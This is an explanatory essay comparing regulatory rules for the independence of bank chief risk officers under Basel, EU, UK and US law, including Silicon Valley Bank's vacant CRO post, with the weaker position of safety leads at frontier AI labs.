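# Independence rules for bank chief risk officers compared with the position of safety leads at frontier AI labs

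## What is a chief risk officer, and what makes one independent?

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior manager in charge of a bank's risk management staff, who estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades and object when colleagues want to risk too much. Bank regulators expect the CRO of a large bank to answer to both the board of directors and the chief executive, to run no business line, and to keep the job unless the board agrees to the removal. The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people in comparable jobs to judge whether a new model could cause severe harm, but these companies mostly wrote the rules for those jobs themselves. Whether these people are as independent as a CRO depends on whom they report to, how they are paid and what authority they have, which is often unclear from their job titles.

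### How a bank divides power

A board of directors supervises a company's management. In a bank, the board approves the strategy, selects the chief executive officer (CEO) and is ultimately responsible for the bank's soundness. The CEO and the other senior managers run the bank from day to day and answer to the board. In many countries some managers also sit on the board. Independent directors are important because a board made up only of managers would be supervising itself. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines an independent director in its current guidance, the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), as a board member who has no management role and is under no other influence that would impede objective judgement.

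Boards delegate their more detailed work to committees of their members but remain responsible for it. The audit committee oversees financial reporting and the auditors. The risk committee advises the full board on how much risk to accept, checks that managers stay within that limit, and oversees the CRO.

Directors work part-time, though, and learn most of what they know about the bank from the managers they supervise. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), a report by bank supervisors from seven countries, records that several senior managers admitted to a gap between the risks their firms were taking and the risks their boards thought the firms were taking. Letting the CRO speak directly to the board is one way to close that gap.

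### One loan and three lines of defence

Most large banks split responsibility for risk among the people who take risks, the people who oversee the risk-taking, and internal auditors who check both. Bankers call this the three lines of defence.

Suppose a developer asks a bank for £40 million to build an office block. A lender on the commercial property desk wants to do the deal because the fees and interest will count towards the desk's results and the lender's bonus. The desk is the first line of defence, which means it takes the risk and is responsible for managing it. The lender therefore has to assess whether the developer can repay, record that assessment, and monitor the loan once it is paid out.

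The file then goes to the risk management function, which is part of the second line. A credit officer there, who earns nothing from the deal, reviews it again, checking what would happen to repayments if rents fell by a fifth and how much the bank has already lent against offices in the same city. If the loan would take the bank close to its limit for commercial property, the officer may ask for a smaller loan or more collateral. Compliance staff, also in the second line, check that the deal breaks no law. Once the bank has lent the money, the risk function adds the loan to its running total of the bank's exposures and reports that total to senior management and the risk committee.

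A year later internal audit, the third line, pulls the file as part of a sample. The auditors check whether the desk did its assessment, whether the credit officer really challenged it, and whether the limit would have stopped a loan that breached it. They have little interest in whether the office block was a good idea. Their findings are credible only if they did not help design or run the risk function. NCUA's *Three Lines of Defense*, guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, describes much the same sequence, in which the business unit completes a risk assessment, the oversight function reviews it, and internal audit examines the work of both.

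The scheme works less neatly in practice than on paper. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, acknowledges that problems large and small kept occurring, so much so that critics periodically judged the model badly designed, badly implemented or both. It also describes tensions between the lines. Part of the trouble is that dividing up the duties does not settle whose decision stands when the lender and the credit officer disagree.

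### What a CRO does, and why people lean on them

Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former CRO, told Banking Dive that the job is mainly to build the bank's system for managing risk and to provide "effective challenge" to the business leaders who decide which risks to take. In a typical week, a CRO reviews how close each business is to its risk limits, sits in meetings that consider large deals and new products, and keeps directors informed. Helga Houston, CRO of Huntington Bancshares, a regional bank in Ohio, told American Banker that she was in touch with the chair of her board's risk committee almost weekly. The job covers many kinds of risk and is no longer mainly about loans. In EY/IIF's *Shifting priorities* (2026), an annual survey of bank CROs, 86% named cybersecurity and technology among the five risks that would need most of their attention over the next year, while 62% named credit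 and 59% named digital fraud.

The hard part of a CRO's job is challenging business decisions, because people can see who made a profitable deal but not who prevented a loss. The consultant Susan Krause Bell told American Banker that success for a CRO might mean stopping a line of revenue. *Risk Is Our Business*, published in the Federal Reserve System's Community Banking Connections, notes that some bankers still regard risk management as a cost centre.

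Two bankers described in 2008 how business teams pressed risk managers to approve deals. An anonymous risk manager, whose account The Economist published and CFO, a finance magazine, reprinted, worked in a department that approved or refused deals proposed by bankers and traders. A team would arrive having worked on a proposal for weeks, while the risk managers had received it an hour before the meeting. The risk managers' instinct was often to refuse, but they struggled to produce a hard argument on the spot, and the business side would "simply not take no for an answer" when the profits were big enough. They reluctantly approved marginal deals. CDO Joe (2008), a pseudonymous former banker, admitted that his team had used pressure from senior staff to push the risk department towards approving a proposal. Only timing stopped the deal, which would have earned a few million in fees and left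 the bank holding billions in loans that were losing value.

Both men wrote with hindsight and neither gave a name, so the details can't be checked. Their accounts fit an October 2008 KPMG survey of more than 500 senior bank risk managers, summarised by NC State, in which respondents listed the risk function's lack of influence among the causes of the crisis, though that explanation suited them. The anonymous risk manager's most useful detail is that his department already had a separate reporting line to the board, which regulators had encouraged to promote independence. The department approved the deals anyway, and he thought the separation had soured relations with the traders he was supposed to monitor.

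Why might a formally independent risk manager fail to restrain anyone? In 2009 three economists, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management*, built a small model of the problem. A trader proposes one of two assets, and a risk manager approves or refuses it. A public signal shows which asset is likelier to pay off, and the signal is right with probability μ, which is more than one half. The trader earns a bonus if the asset pays and loses nothing if it fails. The bonus is larger on the riskier asset (g₁) than on the safer one (g₂), so the trader is tempted to propose the riskier asset whatever the signal. The risk manager also gains something when an approved asset pays, h₁ on the riskier asset and h₂ on the safer one, and approves only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of tying up the bank's capital. When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader proposes it only if

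μ · F(μh₂) · g₂ > (1 − μ) · F((1 − μ)h₁) · g₁

where F(x) is the probability that the capital cost turns out to be below x. Each side multiplies the chance that the asset pays, the chance that the risk manager approves it, and the trader's bonus.

Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, F(x) equals x, and the risk manager earns the same whichever asset pays. The condition reduces to 0.49g₂ > 0.09g₁, so the trader follows the signal as long as the risky bonus (g₁) is less than about 5.4 times the safe one (g₂). If the risk manager's reward doubles when the risky asset pays, the threshold falls to about 2.7 times, and a trader whose risky bonus is between 2.7 and 5.4 times the safe one no longer follows the signal. This is the argument for not tying a risk manager's pay to the profits under review.

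Landier and colleagues then let the trader offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a lucrative future on the trading desk. Under some conditions the offer defeats a check that would otherwise have worked, and those conditions become more common as the gap between the trader's rewards and the risk manager's grows. Flat pay may therefore make this problem worse, even though it helps with the earlier one. The model is deliberately simple, and the paper illustrates it with anecdotes from UBS and Société Générale but doesn't test it on data. Still, it shows how a risk manager with full power to refuse can fail to restrain anybody because of who controls pay and careers.

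### Why regulators wrote rules for the post

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, large banks in the United States and Europe failed or needed public money. At the banks the Senior Supervisors Group examined, people who brought in revenue had clearly outranked the people who managed risk. The Basel Committee, which had issued guidance on bank governance in 1999 and revised it in 2006, revised it again in 2010. The new version, *Principles for enhancing corporate governance*, called on large and internationally active banks to have a CRO or equivalent, within a risk function that had authority, independence and access to the board.

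The *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) by the FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that almost all the firms it surveyed now had a CRO who was responsible for risk across the whole firm and had no responsibility for earning revenue. Regulation may not be the only reason, since many firms had gone further than their national guidance required, perhaps to regain the confidence of markets. The new arrangements were often weak. Many firms reported that their CRO could "access" the board, but the FSB could not tell how this worked in practice, and only a few firms involved the chair of the risk committee in judging the CRO's performance.

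### The comparable job at an AI company

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Such labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding whether to train or release them. These risks include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developers can no longer control. Titles vary (head of preparedness at OpenAI, Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic), but each lab's safety lead is the person most responsible for judging these risks in each new model.

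Safety leads and CROs face the same conflict. If tests on a finished model suggest it could coach an amateur through a dangerous step in growing a pathogen, a safety lead who recommends delay is asking the company to hold back an expensive product while its rivals sell theirs. The executives who receive that recommendation may also decide the safety lead's pay and prospects. The safety lead is arguably in a weaker position than the CRO. A CRO can often point to a numerical limit and to decades of records on how loans go bad, whereas a lab has no such record for catastrophes that have never happened, so the safety lead's evidence is easier to dispute and overrule. A bank also has a supervisor, a public authority that examines it and can order it to change, and a CRO's warning carries more weight when the supervisor may later ask what the bank did about it.

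### Six tests of independence

"Independent" can describe several different arrangements, and a company may offer some without the others. Six questions separate them.

1. To whom does the person report? If the only line runs to the CEO, the board hears bad news when the CEO chooses to pass it on.

2. Can the person meet the board, or its risk committee, without executives in the room? Few people will tell directors that the CEO is taking too much risk while the CEO is listening.

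3. Does the person also run what they judge? Bankers call it dual hatting when one person holds both an oversight post and a post whose risks it oversees. A CRO who also ran the property desk would be reviewing their own loans.

4. Who can remove the person, and who is told? James Lam, a risk consultant who once chaired the risk committee of E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he had sought a written rule that the CEO could not hire or fire the CRO without the committee's approval. Telling outsiders matters as well, because it makes a quiet dismissal harder.

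5. Who sets the person's pay and budget? Lam wanted his rule to cover the CRO's pay too. The budget deserves the same attention, since a risk team too small to examine a proposal properly will end up taking the proposer's word for it.

6. Can the person stop a decision, or only advise against it?

Practitioners disagree about whether a CRO should have a veto. Edward Schreiber, then CRO of Zions Bancorp in Utah, told American Banker that most CROs can veto or object to what a business line wants to do. Holmquist said in Banking Dive that current thinking favours a CRO who leads "by influence, not by authority". The Basel Committee notes that some banks take a middle course and let the CRO veto loans but not approve them, because a CRO who formally approves a loan may find it awkward to criticise it later. A CRO without a veto can still have a real role, but depends heavily on other people's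 willingness to listen.

In a hypothetical case, a lab appoints a safety lead, Ana, who reports to the board's risk committee and not to the CEO, so she fully meets the first test. But under the lab's framework, the CEO decides on each release "after considering" her recommendation. In March, her team finds that a new model gives worrying help with cyberattacks, and on a Monday she recommends a six-week delay for more testing. The CEO considers her memo and releases the model on Thursday. Ana reports this to the risk committee, but it doesn't meet for another three weeks, and by then millions of people are using the model. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything from the board. If the framework had let Ana hold the release until the committee met, the directors could have decided whether to delay it further.

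## What do the Basel principles ask of banks?

The main international guidance on CROs is Principle 6 of the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of its consolidated guidelines dated 1 January 2026. The guidance is about a page long (paragraphs 10.100 to 10.107). Under Principle 6, banks should have an independent risk management function under a CRO, with enough stature, resources and access to the board. A bank that follows it in full passes five of the six tests of independence, some with qualifications. The exception is the power to stop a decision, which each bank decides for itself.

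### Which posts count

Large, complex and internationally active banks should have a CRO, and so should other banks whose risks or local rules call for one. A banking group should have a CRO for the whole group as well as risk officers in its subsidiaries.

Under paragraph 10.104, a bank may give its chief risk officer (CRO) a different title, but the post counts as equivalent only if it meets the independence requirements that apply to a CRO. For example, a "director of risk" who also runs a desk that trades with the bank's own money would not qualify.

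### Reporting lines and private meetings

The Basel Committee wants the CRO to report directly to the board or its risk committee and to have unrestricted access to both. The 2010 guidance, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published for the Committee, was less strict. It allowed the CRO to report to the CEO or another senior manager, as long as the CRO also reported to the board. An October 2014 draft of the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* still allowed formal reporting lines to vary from bank to bank, but the current text does not.

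The Basel principles don't forbid the CRO from also reporting to the CEO, and in practice someone has to approve the CRO's leave and expenses. The Central Bank of Bahrain, whose rulebook closely follows the Basel wording, has the CRO report directly to the risk committee and "administratively to the CEO".

Access to a risk committee is worth little to a CRO if the CEO's allies run it. The Basel Committee therefore wants most of the risk committee's members to be independent, and its chair to be an independent director who chairs neither the board nor any other committee. The CRO should also be able to meet the board or the risk committee without executive directors present. In 2010 the Basel Committee gave non-executive directors the right to ask for such a meeting. Now the CRO can ask for one, which matters most when the directors don't know that anything is wrong.

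A CRO who has to request a private meeting may still alert the CEO by doing so. Bahrain's rule reduces that problem by having the CRO meet directors regularly without the CEO, so no single meeting looks like an accusation.

### Other jobs, past and present

The CRO should not manage or have financial responsibility for any business line or revenue-generating function. The Committee also rejects dual hatting, so the chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief auditor or another senior manager should "in principle" not serve as CRO as well. Even a chief financial officer, who sells no loans, has to present good results to investors and is therefore badly placed to argue that the bank should give up some of those results.

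A footnote relaxes the rule where overlap is unavoidable, as in a small bank that can't afford two people. The two roles should then be compatible and should not weaken the bank's checks and balances. The footnote's example is a CRO who also leads on one type of risk, which is very different from also running lending.

In another footnote, the Committee discusses rotating staff between business lines and risk management, which some banks encourage or require. It sees advantages in this, because risk work gains standing and each side learns how the other thinks. But it says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run, or activities where they took part in business decisions or approvals. For example, a lender who used to arrange office loans could move to the risk function and review loans to shipping companies, but not the office loans.

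The limit covers only past roles. The footnote doesn't address a risk manager who hopes to join the trading desk next year and so has a reason to please it now. The same incentive undermined the risk manager in the model by Landier and colleagues.

Even so, Portilla (2014), writing for the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, asked the Committee to delete the footnote from the draft because readers might take it as an overly prescriptive direction on staffing. The draft footnote described only the benefits of rotation. The Committee kept it, and the current version also includes the limit.

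### Pay and budget

The board or its risk committee should review and approve the CRO's performance, compensation and budget. Including the budget is important because a CEO who can't change the CRO's salary could otherwise cut the CRO's staff.

Under paragraph 10.148, the bank should set pay for everyone in the risk, compliance and audit functions independently of any business line they oversee, and should judge them mainly on their own objectives. A risk manager might earn a bonus for finishing an overdue review of the bank's property loans, but not for growth in property lending. This rule addresses the first danger in the model by Landier and colleagues, where a risk manager who gains from risky assets approves too many of them.

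Paragraph 10.148 does less about the second problem, that a risk manager is easier to win over when the business units are paid much more. Portilla asked the Committee to add that pay for risk and compliance staff should be competitive with pay in the business units, so that these functions wouldn't be left with weaker candidates. The request was partly a plea for freedom to pay people more, but it was a good point, and the paragraph doesn't include it. A board could comply fully and still pay its risk staff so little that they would find it hard to refuse a job on the trading desk.

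### What the CRO can stop

Under Principle 6, the risk function should influence decisions that create material risk and challenge them when necessary, but colleagues can go ahead despite a challenge. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Committee says that the function may in some cases direct the bank to reduce or hedge a risk. If someone decides to exceed a risk limit temporarily, however, the function must report this to the board and monitor the position. The Committee evidently expects that the business will sometimes go ahead despite a risk manager's objection, and wants the directors to know when it does.

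The Basel Committee mentions only in a footnote about credit committees, the internal groups that approve loans, that some banks prefer to let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. It doesn't ask other banks to do the same. A CRO who sits on a credit committee sees proposed loans early, which is useful. But if the CRO votes in January for a £200 million loan to an airline that is missing payments by June, reporting the loan as a bad risk means admitting to a bad vote. Holding only a veto reduces this conflict but doesn't quite remove it, since colleagues can still ask why the CRO didn't use the veto in January.

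The CRO's position is stronger when the bank wants to launch something new. A bank should delay a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risks. The risk function gives its view, although the Committee doesn't specify who orders the delay. The Basel Core Principles, also published by BIS, set out what bank supervisors should check. They add that a bank's policies should require the board or one of its committees to approve major new products. A CRO who fails to persuade the CEO can therefore make the case to the directors before the launch. Ana, the safety lead in the earlier hypothetical, had no such chance, because her CEO could release the model before the risk committee met.

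### The removal rule, clause by clause

Under paragraph 10.107, the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment or dismissal of a CRO and "other changes" to the position. Without the words "other changes", a CEO who couldn't dismiss a CRO might move half the job to someone else or make the CRO report to the chief financial officer. The paragraph does not list acceptable grounds for dismissal or require the directors to hear the CRO before they vote. The risk committee can approve the dismissal alone, so the full board need not discuss it.

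If a bank removes its CRO, it should also disclose this publicly, but it need not publish the reasons. A short statement thanking the CRO for their service would be enough, and the Basel paragraph sets no deadline for it. Outsiders would at least know that the CRO had left the post and could ask questions.

Finally, the bank should discuss the reasons for the dismissal with its supervisor. This requirement doesn't give the supervisor a veto. The discussion can take place after the CRO has left, and the supervisor may hear only the bank's side. Still, the Committee expects supervisors to keep in regular contact with the risk function, so the supervisor may already know what the CRO thought. Supervisors should also have the power to compel changes in a bank's policies or senior management. This is probably the most valuable of the three protections, because a CEO who expects to justify the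 dismissal to someone with those powers has a reason to hesitate.

It is unclear whether the rule applies when a CRO resigns under pressure, for example after the CEO tells them to go quietly or face a humiliating vote. One could argue that the bank had in effect "removed" the CRO, or that any departure is a change to the position. A bank that wanted to avoid the rule would answer that the CRO chose to leave, and that a board can't sensibly approve or refuse a resignation.

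The 2010 guidance covered removal of the chief risk officer "for any reason", required the board's prior approval, and said the bank should "generally" disclose the removal. The 2014 draft dropped "for any reason", the word "generally" and the requirement that approval come first. It let the risk committee approve in place of the board, made disclosure the rule, and extended approval to appointments, other changes, pay and budget. The final text, the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), superseded the 2010 guidance. The Financial Stability Institute's summary of it, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), gives the same approval rule as the draft. But the 2010 formula survives almost word for word in the April 2024 version of the Core Principles. Two removal rules are therefore current. The 2015 rule is firmer about disclosure, and the one in the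 Core Principles is firmer about the full board approving in advance. "For any reason" widens the grounds that the rule covers, but it doesn't settle who does the removing.

In the letter, Portilla complained repeatedly that the draft would draw boards into management's work, but did not object to the removal clause. Many large banks may already have worked this way. A less flattering explanation is that they expected boards would rarely refuse a determined CEO.

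### How binding the principles are

Principle 6 is guidance that supplements the Basel Committee's standards. Member countries have agreed to implement the standards in full for their internationally active banks, but each country's authorities apply the governance chapter as they see fit, in proportion to the bank's size and complexity. Some countries would need to change their laws before applying it. The Committee's programme for checking whether members have adopted its standards doesn't cover the guidelines.

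The Core Principles have more weight because they are a standard, which the Basel Committee (2024) describes as the minimum for sound supervisory practice. But they are addressed to supervisors, and the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* notes that assessments of a country's compliance are voluntary. Neither text would by itself give a dismissed CRO a legal claim.

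Binding rules come from national law. Better Regulation's *Chief Risk Officer* (2015) reproduces Ireland's rules, a simple example. Every bank there must appoint a CRO, except those below the "high impact" category that are too small or simple to justify a dedicated one. The United States wrote its own rules for large banks, while the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom took two rather different approaches.

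### The EU: no removal without the overseers' consent

The EU's rule is in Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must write into their own legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended it and gave them until 10 January 2026 to write the changes into national law, with some parts applying later.

Under the text that the Council of the EU adopted, the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit must be independent senior managers with direct access to the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the board in its role as overseer of the executives. In countries such as Germany, where banks have two boards, this is the supervisory board, which has no executive members. A bank may not remove any of the three heads without that body's prior approval. The 2013 version of the directive already gave the head of risk this protection,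 and the amendment extended it to the other two. Smaller banks may give the risk job to a senior person with other duties if this creates no conflict of interest.

The directive is stricter than Basel in some other respects. Significant banks must have a risk committee made up entirely of non-executives, as the European Union had already required in 2013, whereas Basel asks for a majority of independent members. These conditions differ slightly because a non-executive may still have ties to the bank. A board committee must also directly oversee the pay of the head of risk.

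Article 76 contains only the first of Basel's three removal clauses. It doesn't require the bank to announce the removal or discuss the reasons with the supervisor. Article 91a partly makes up for this. At large banks, the supervisor must assess whether the heads of control functions are suitable, and can block or remove those who are not. It will therefore at least examine the successor, and can ask why there is a vacancy. The bank must also promptly tell the supervisor about new facts that could affect a head's suitability.

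Article 91a could also help a hostile CEO. It requires a bank that finds its head of risk unsuitable to remove that person or fix the problem, so a CEO might try to present a disagreement about risk as incompetence. The board members who oversee management would still have to approve the removal, and would need to judge whether the dispute was about competence or risk.

*CRD6* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, adds that banks must now keep written statements of the responsibilities of each senior manager and key function holder, and that the penalty regime now covers key function holders. The UK had already built its own system around this kind of personal responsibility.

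### The UK: a post that needs the regulator's approval

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, the "chief risk function" is one of the senior posts that nobody may hold without the regulators' prior approval. Each holder has a statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area it covers, the regulators can take action against the holder personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This gives a CRO in the UK a strong reason to put objections in writing.

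The UK rules also make one non-executive director, usually the chair of the risk committee, personally responsible for safeguarding the independence of the risk function. If a CEO forces out a CRO, the regulators know which director to ask. The UK kept the EU's 2013 rule that a bank can't remove its head of risk without the board's prior approval. A bank must also tell the regulators when a senior manager leaves, and why, even if the manager resigned. It could still give a polite reason for a forced resignation, but the regulators would know that the CRO had left.

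### A dismissal, step by step

Imagine a large bank in a country that follows the Basel texts and adds nothing to them. The CEO wants to offer small firms loans that a computer model approves within minutes. The CRO, Priya, objects that the bank cannot yet monitor these loans once it has made them. The CEO now wants to replace Priya.

| Step | Directors | Supervisor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's team assesses the product and recommends a delay | Read her objection in her report to the risk committee | May hear of it in routine contact with her team | Learns nothing |
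| The CEO asks the risk committee to approve her dismissal, citing poor working relations | Hear the CEO's reasons | Learns nothing, unless someone calls | Learns nothing |
| Priya asks to see the committee without executive directors | Hear that the real dispute is about the product | Learns nothing, unless she calls | Learns nothing |
| The committee refuses, and Priya stays | Know about the whole dispute | Has no right under the removal clause to hear of a failed attempt | Learns nothing |
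| Or the committee agrees, and Priya goes | Know about the whole dispute | Hears the bank's reasons, and can ask for hers | Learns that she has gone, but not why |

The product itself still needs the approval of the board or one of its committees. If Priya has gone, the directors may have to decide with only her written objection, and Principle 6 doesn't require them to wait for her successor.

An easier option for the CEO is to show Priya the request for her dismissal before going to the committee, and offer her a year's pay to resign. The Basel Committee discourages large payments made to departing executives regardless of performance, but a year's pay might not seem large. If she accepts, the bank can claim that it removed nobody. The risk committee would vote on her replacement but not on her departure, and the bank could argue that it owed the supervisor no explanation. Stock-exchange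 rules might still require the bank to announce that she is leaving. UK regulators would receive a notice giving a reason for her departure, and would have to judge whether to believe it.

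## What does US law require, and where does it stop?

Two US regulators have written rules for CROs at large banks, but only the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers who can fire a CRO. The Federal Reserve regulates bank holding companies, which own most large American banks. It requires a large holding company's CRO to report to both the CEO and the board's risk committee. The OCC, the part of the US Treasury that supervises banks with a national charter, has guidelines that require directors to approve a CRO's removal. In December 2025, it proposed exempting most of the banks that now follow these guidelines.

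Many banking groups have to follow both the Federal Reserve's rules, which apply to the parent company, and the OCC's guidelines, which apply to the bank. The OCC's guidelines don't apply if the bank has a state charter, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

### Which companies need a CRO

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large bank holding companies. Those standards are in the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY (*12 CFR Part 252*), which dates from 2014.

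A holding company's obligations depend on its total assets, averaged over the last four quarters. Section 252.22 requires a company with $50 billion or more to have a risk committee and a CRO. Once its assets reach $100 billion, section 252.33 applies instead. The government's online copy of the regulation, eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*, still listed both thresholds in July 2026.

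Companies get time to comply after they grow past a threshold. For example, a company whose average first reaches $50 billion on 31 March 2026 has until 1 April 2028, while one whose average first reaches $100 billion that day has until 1 April 2027.

The two sections are almost identical, and their CRO clauses are the same. Section 252.33 also makes the risk committee responsible for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs short of cash to pay its depositors and lenders. The rules on a CRO's independence therefore stay the same as a company grows from $60 billion to $3 trillion, although the rules on cash and capital become much tougher.

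### The risk committee

The risk committee must have a written charter approved by the full board. Overseeing risk must be its only job, so a board can't give that job to its audit committee. The committee must report directly to the board, meet at least once a quarter, and keep full records of its proceedings and decisions, which examiners can read.

At least one member of the risk committee must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The Federal Reserve also requires the committee's chair to be an outsider. The chair can't have worked for the company in the past three years, or belong to the immediate family of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The chair must also qualify as an independent director under the standards for listed companies.

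Nobody else on the committee has to pass these tests. The committee as a whole must be "independent", but the Federal Reserve, unlike the Basel Committee, sets no minimum number of independent members.

### The CRO's duties, pay and two bosses

The CRO needs the same kind of experience as the risk committee's expert. The CRO must oversee the setting of company-wide risk limits, check that the businesses keep to them, and test the company's controls. The CRO must also report weaknesses in risk management and emerging risks to the committee, and resolve the weaknesses "in a timely manner".

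Delivering bad news is easier when the law requires it. Resolving a weakness is harder, because the Federal Reserve makes the CRO responsible for this without granting the power to do it. If a trading desk values its positions with a faulty model, the CRO must ensure that somebody fixes it, but section 252.33 gives the CRO no right to stop the desk from trading in the meantime.

The CRO's pay and other incentives must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks. A large award of company shares is hard to judge by this test because it gives the CRO a reason to care about both the company's survival and this year's profits. The Federal Reserve sets no formula and, unlike the Basel Committee, doesn't require directors to approve the amount.

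Finally, the CRO must report directly to both the risk committee and the CEO. Through the committee, directors hear from the CRO at least every quarter, even if the CEO would prefer otherwise. Reporting to the CEO also helps, because a CRO who works with the CEO every day learns about deals and new products early, and colleagues are less likely to ignore a senior manager.

The CEO is at the bank every day, while the directors visit only a few times a year. Suppose a CRO finds that the mortgage business is underestimating its losses, and the CEO asks him to keep quiet until after the quarterly results. The CRO can refuse, because he has a legal duty to tell the committee. The CEO can then give him a bad appraisal, turn down his request for more analysts and stop inviting him to meetings. Section 252.33 gives the CRO no right to see the committee alone, so he may have to present his findings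 with the CEO in the room. Cutting the CRO's bonus in retaliation would arguably breach the pay clause, since it would punish him for an objective assessment.

### No rule on dismissal

The Basel principles protect a chief risk officer (CRO) from dismissal, but neither of Regulation YY's CRO sections mentions dismissal. Under those sections, a holding company can remove its CRO without holding a vote of the directors, announcing it publicly or notifying the Federal Reserve.

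The nearest substitute is a clause requiring "processes and systems for ensuring the independence of the risk-management function". The Federal Reserve could argue that a company that fired Daniel for his report had no such processes. But the clause's general wording gives that argument weak support, and Daniel would already have lost his job by the time anyone settled it.

Other rules fill only part of the gap. A company's own committee charter may require a vote. US securities rules require a listed company to announce the departure of its CEO or finance chief within four business days, but they require the same for a CRO only if the CRO is among the company's highest-paid executives.

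Regulation YY has separate rules for the US operations of foreign banks. Section 252.144 (eCFR, *Risk-management and risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations*) covers foreign banks with at least $100 billion in assets worldwide but less than $100 billion in the United States. A bank with US assets of $50 billion or more needs a US risk committee and a US CRO, who must work in the country. Below that level, the bank only has to certify each year that a committee of its global board oversees its US risks and has one experienced member.

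A foreign bank's US CRO reports to the US risk committee and to the bank's global CRO, unless the Federal Reserve approves another arrangement. The global CRO is also a risk manager, and so has less reason than a CEO to resent bad news. The US CRO must also meet the Federal Reserve regularly and keep it informed about material risks, so a warning can reach the supervisor without going through the CEO. Section 252.33 places no such duty on the CRO of an American company. However, the US risk committee needs only one outside member, who doesn't have to be the chair, and section 252.144 contains no provision on dismissal either.

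### The OCC's heightened standards

The OCC has a rule on dismissal in its "heightened standards" for large banks (12 CFR part 30, appendix D). It began telling large banks informally in 2010 what it expected of their risk management, and turned those expectations into written guidelines in 2014. The guidelines cover nationally chartered banks, federal savings associations and insured federal branches of foreign banks if they have at least $50 billion in assets. Some smaller banks also have to follow them, for example because they share a parent with a larger one.

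The guidelines call the post "chief risk executive" and place it one level below the CEO. The OCC put the main protections in the definition of "independent risk management". To fit the definition, a bank must give its chief risk executive unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee must approve "all decisions" on appointing or removing the chief risk executive, as well as the executive's annual pay. No executive from a front line unit may oversee the risk managers. Front line units include those that earn revenue, cut costs, or provide operational support or technology.

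The OCC also says that risk managers should inform both the CEO and the board or its risk committee when their view of a risk differs significantly from a business unit's. They should inform the directors if their view differs significantly from the CEO's, or if the CEO ignores the bank's risk rules or fails to hold business units to them. At a national bank, Daniel would therefore have written instructions to take his disagreement with the CEO to the directors, and the CEO would need their approval to fire him for doing so.

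| Test of independence | Regulation YY, for holding companies | Heightened standards, for national banks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Risk committee and CEO | One level below the CEO, with unrestricted access to the board |
| Meeting directors alone | No stated right | No stated right, but must tell directors about major disagreements with the CEO |
| Running what they judge | Company must ensure the risk function's independence; no specific ban | No front line executive may oversee risk managers |
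| Removal | No rule | Board or risk committee approves; no duty to announce it or explain it to the OCC |
| Pay and budget | Pay must suit an objective assessment; no named approver | Board or risk committee approves pay; staffing must be adequate |
| Stopping a decision | No veto | No veto |

These are guidelines, not regulations. When the OCC (2014) adopted them, it explained that it must demand a plan to fix the problem if a bank breaches a safety standard in a regulation, but can choose whether to demand one if the standard is in a guideline. A bank that receives a demand has 30 days to submit its plan. If the plan is inadequate, or the bank fails to carry it out, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it in court or with fines. A CEO who dismissed a chief risk executive without asking the board could therefore expose the bank to a public order or fines, but only if the OCC decided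 to pursue the breach.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had no CRO for almost eight months of 2022. Its parent, SVB Financial Group, had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Laura Izurieta stopped serving as CRO on 29 April 2022, and her successor, Kim Olson, started on 27 December. During the gap, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's bonds lost value. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, about ten weeks after Olson started.

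SVB's growth gave it a grace period before section 252.33 applied, but it was already large enough for section 252.22, which has the same CRO clauses. Under both, a company "must appoint" a CRO, but the Federal Reserve sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves, so SVB could say that it was looking for a replacement. It would have had more difficulty with the requirement that the risk committee review reports from the CRO at least quarterly, because it had no CRO to write one from July to September 2022.

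According to the company's proxy statement, filed in early March 2023, it began talks with Izurieta in early 2022 about her leaving the role. No federal rule required the directors to approve her departure. Regulation YY has no such requirement, and the OCC's guidelines didn't apply because the bank had a California charter. Even if they had applied, the company might have argued that a negotiated exit was not a removal.

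Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of SVB's failure in April 2023. He concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. The full board had not received adequate information about those risks, and senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. Barr also criticized the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors had not understood how serious SVB's weaknesses were as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

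In May 2022, during the vacancy, the supervisors issued three findings, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating and judged the parent's governance and controls deficient. The company therefore no longer counted as "well managed" and faced limits on its expansion. In November they issued a finding on how it managed interest-rate risk. They also began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank commits to fixing its problems, but hadn't finished it when SVB failed. Despite these actions, the company didn't install a CRO until late December.

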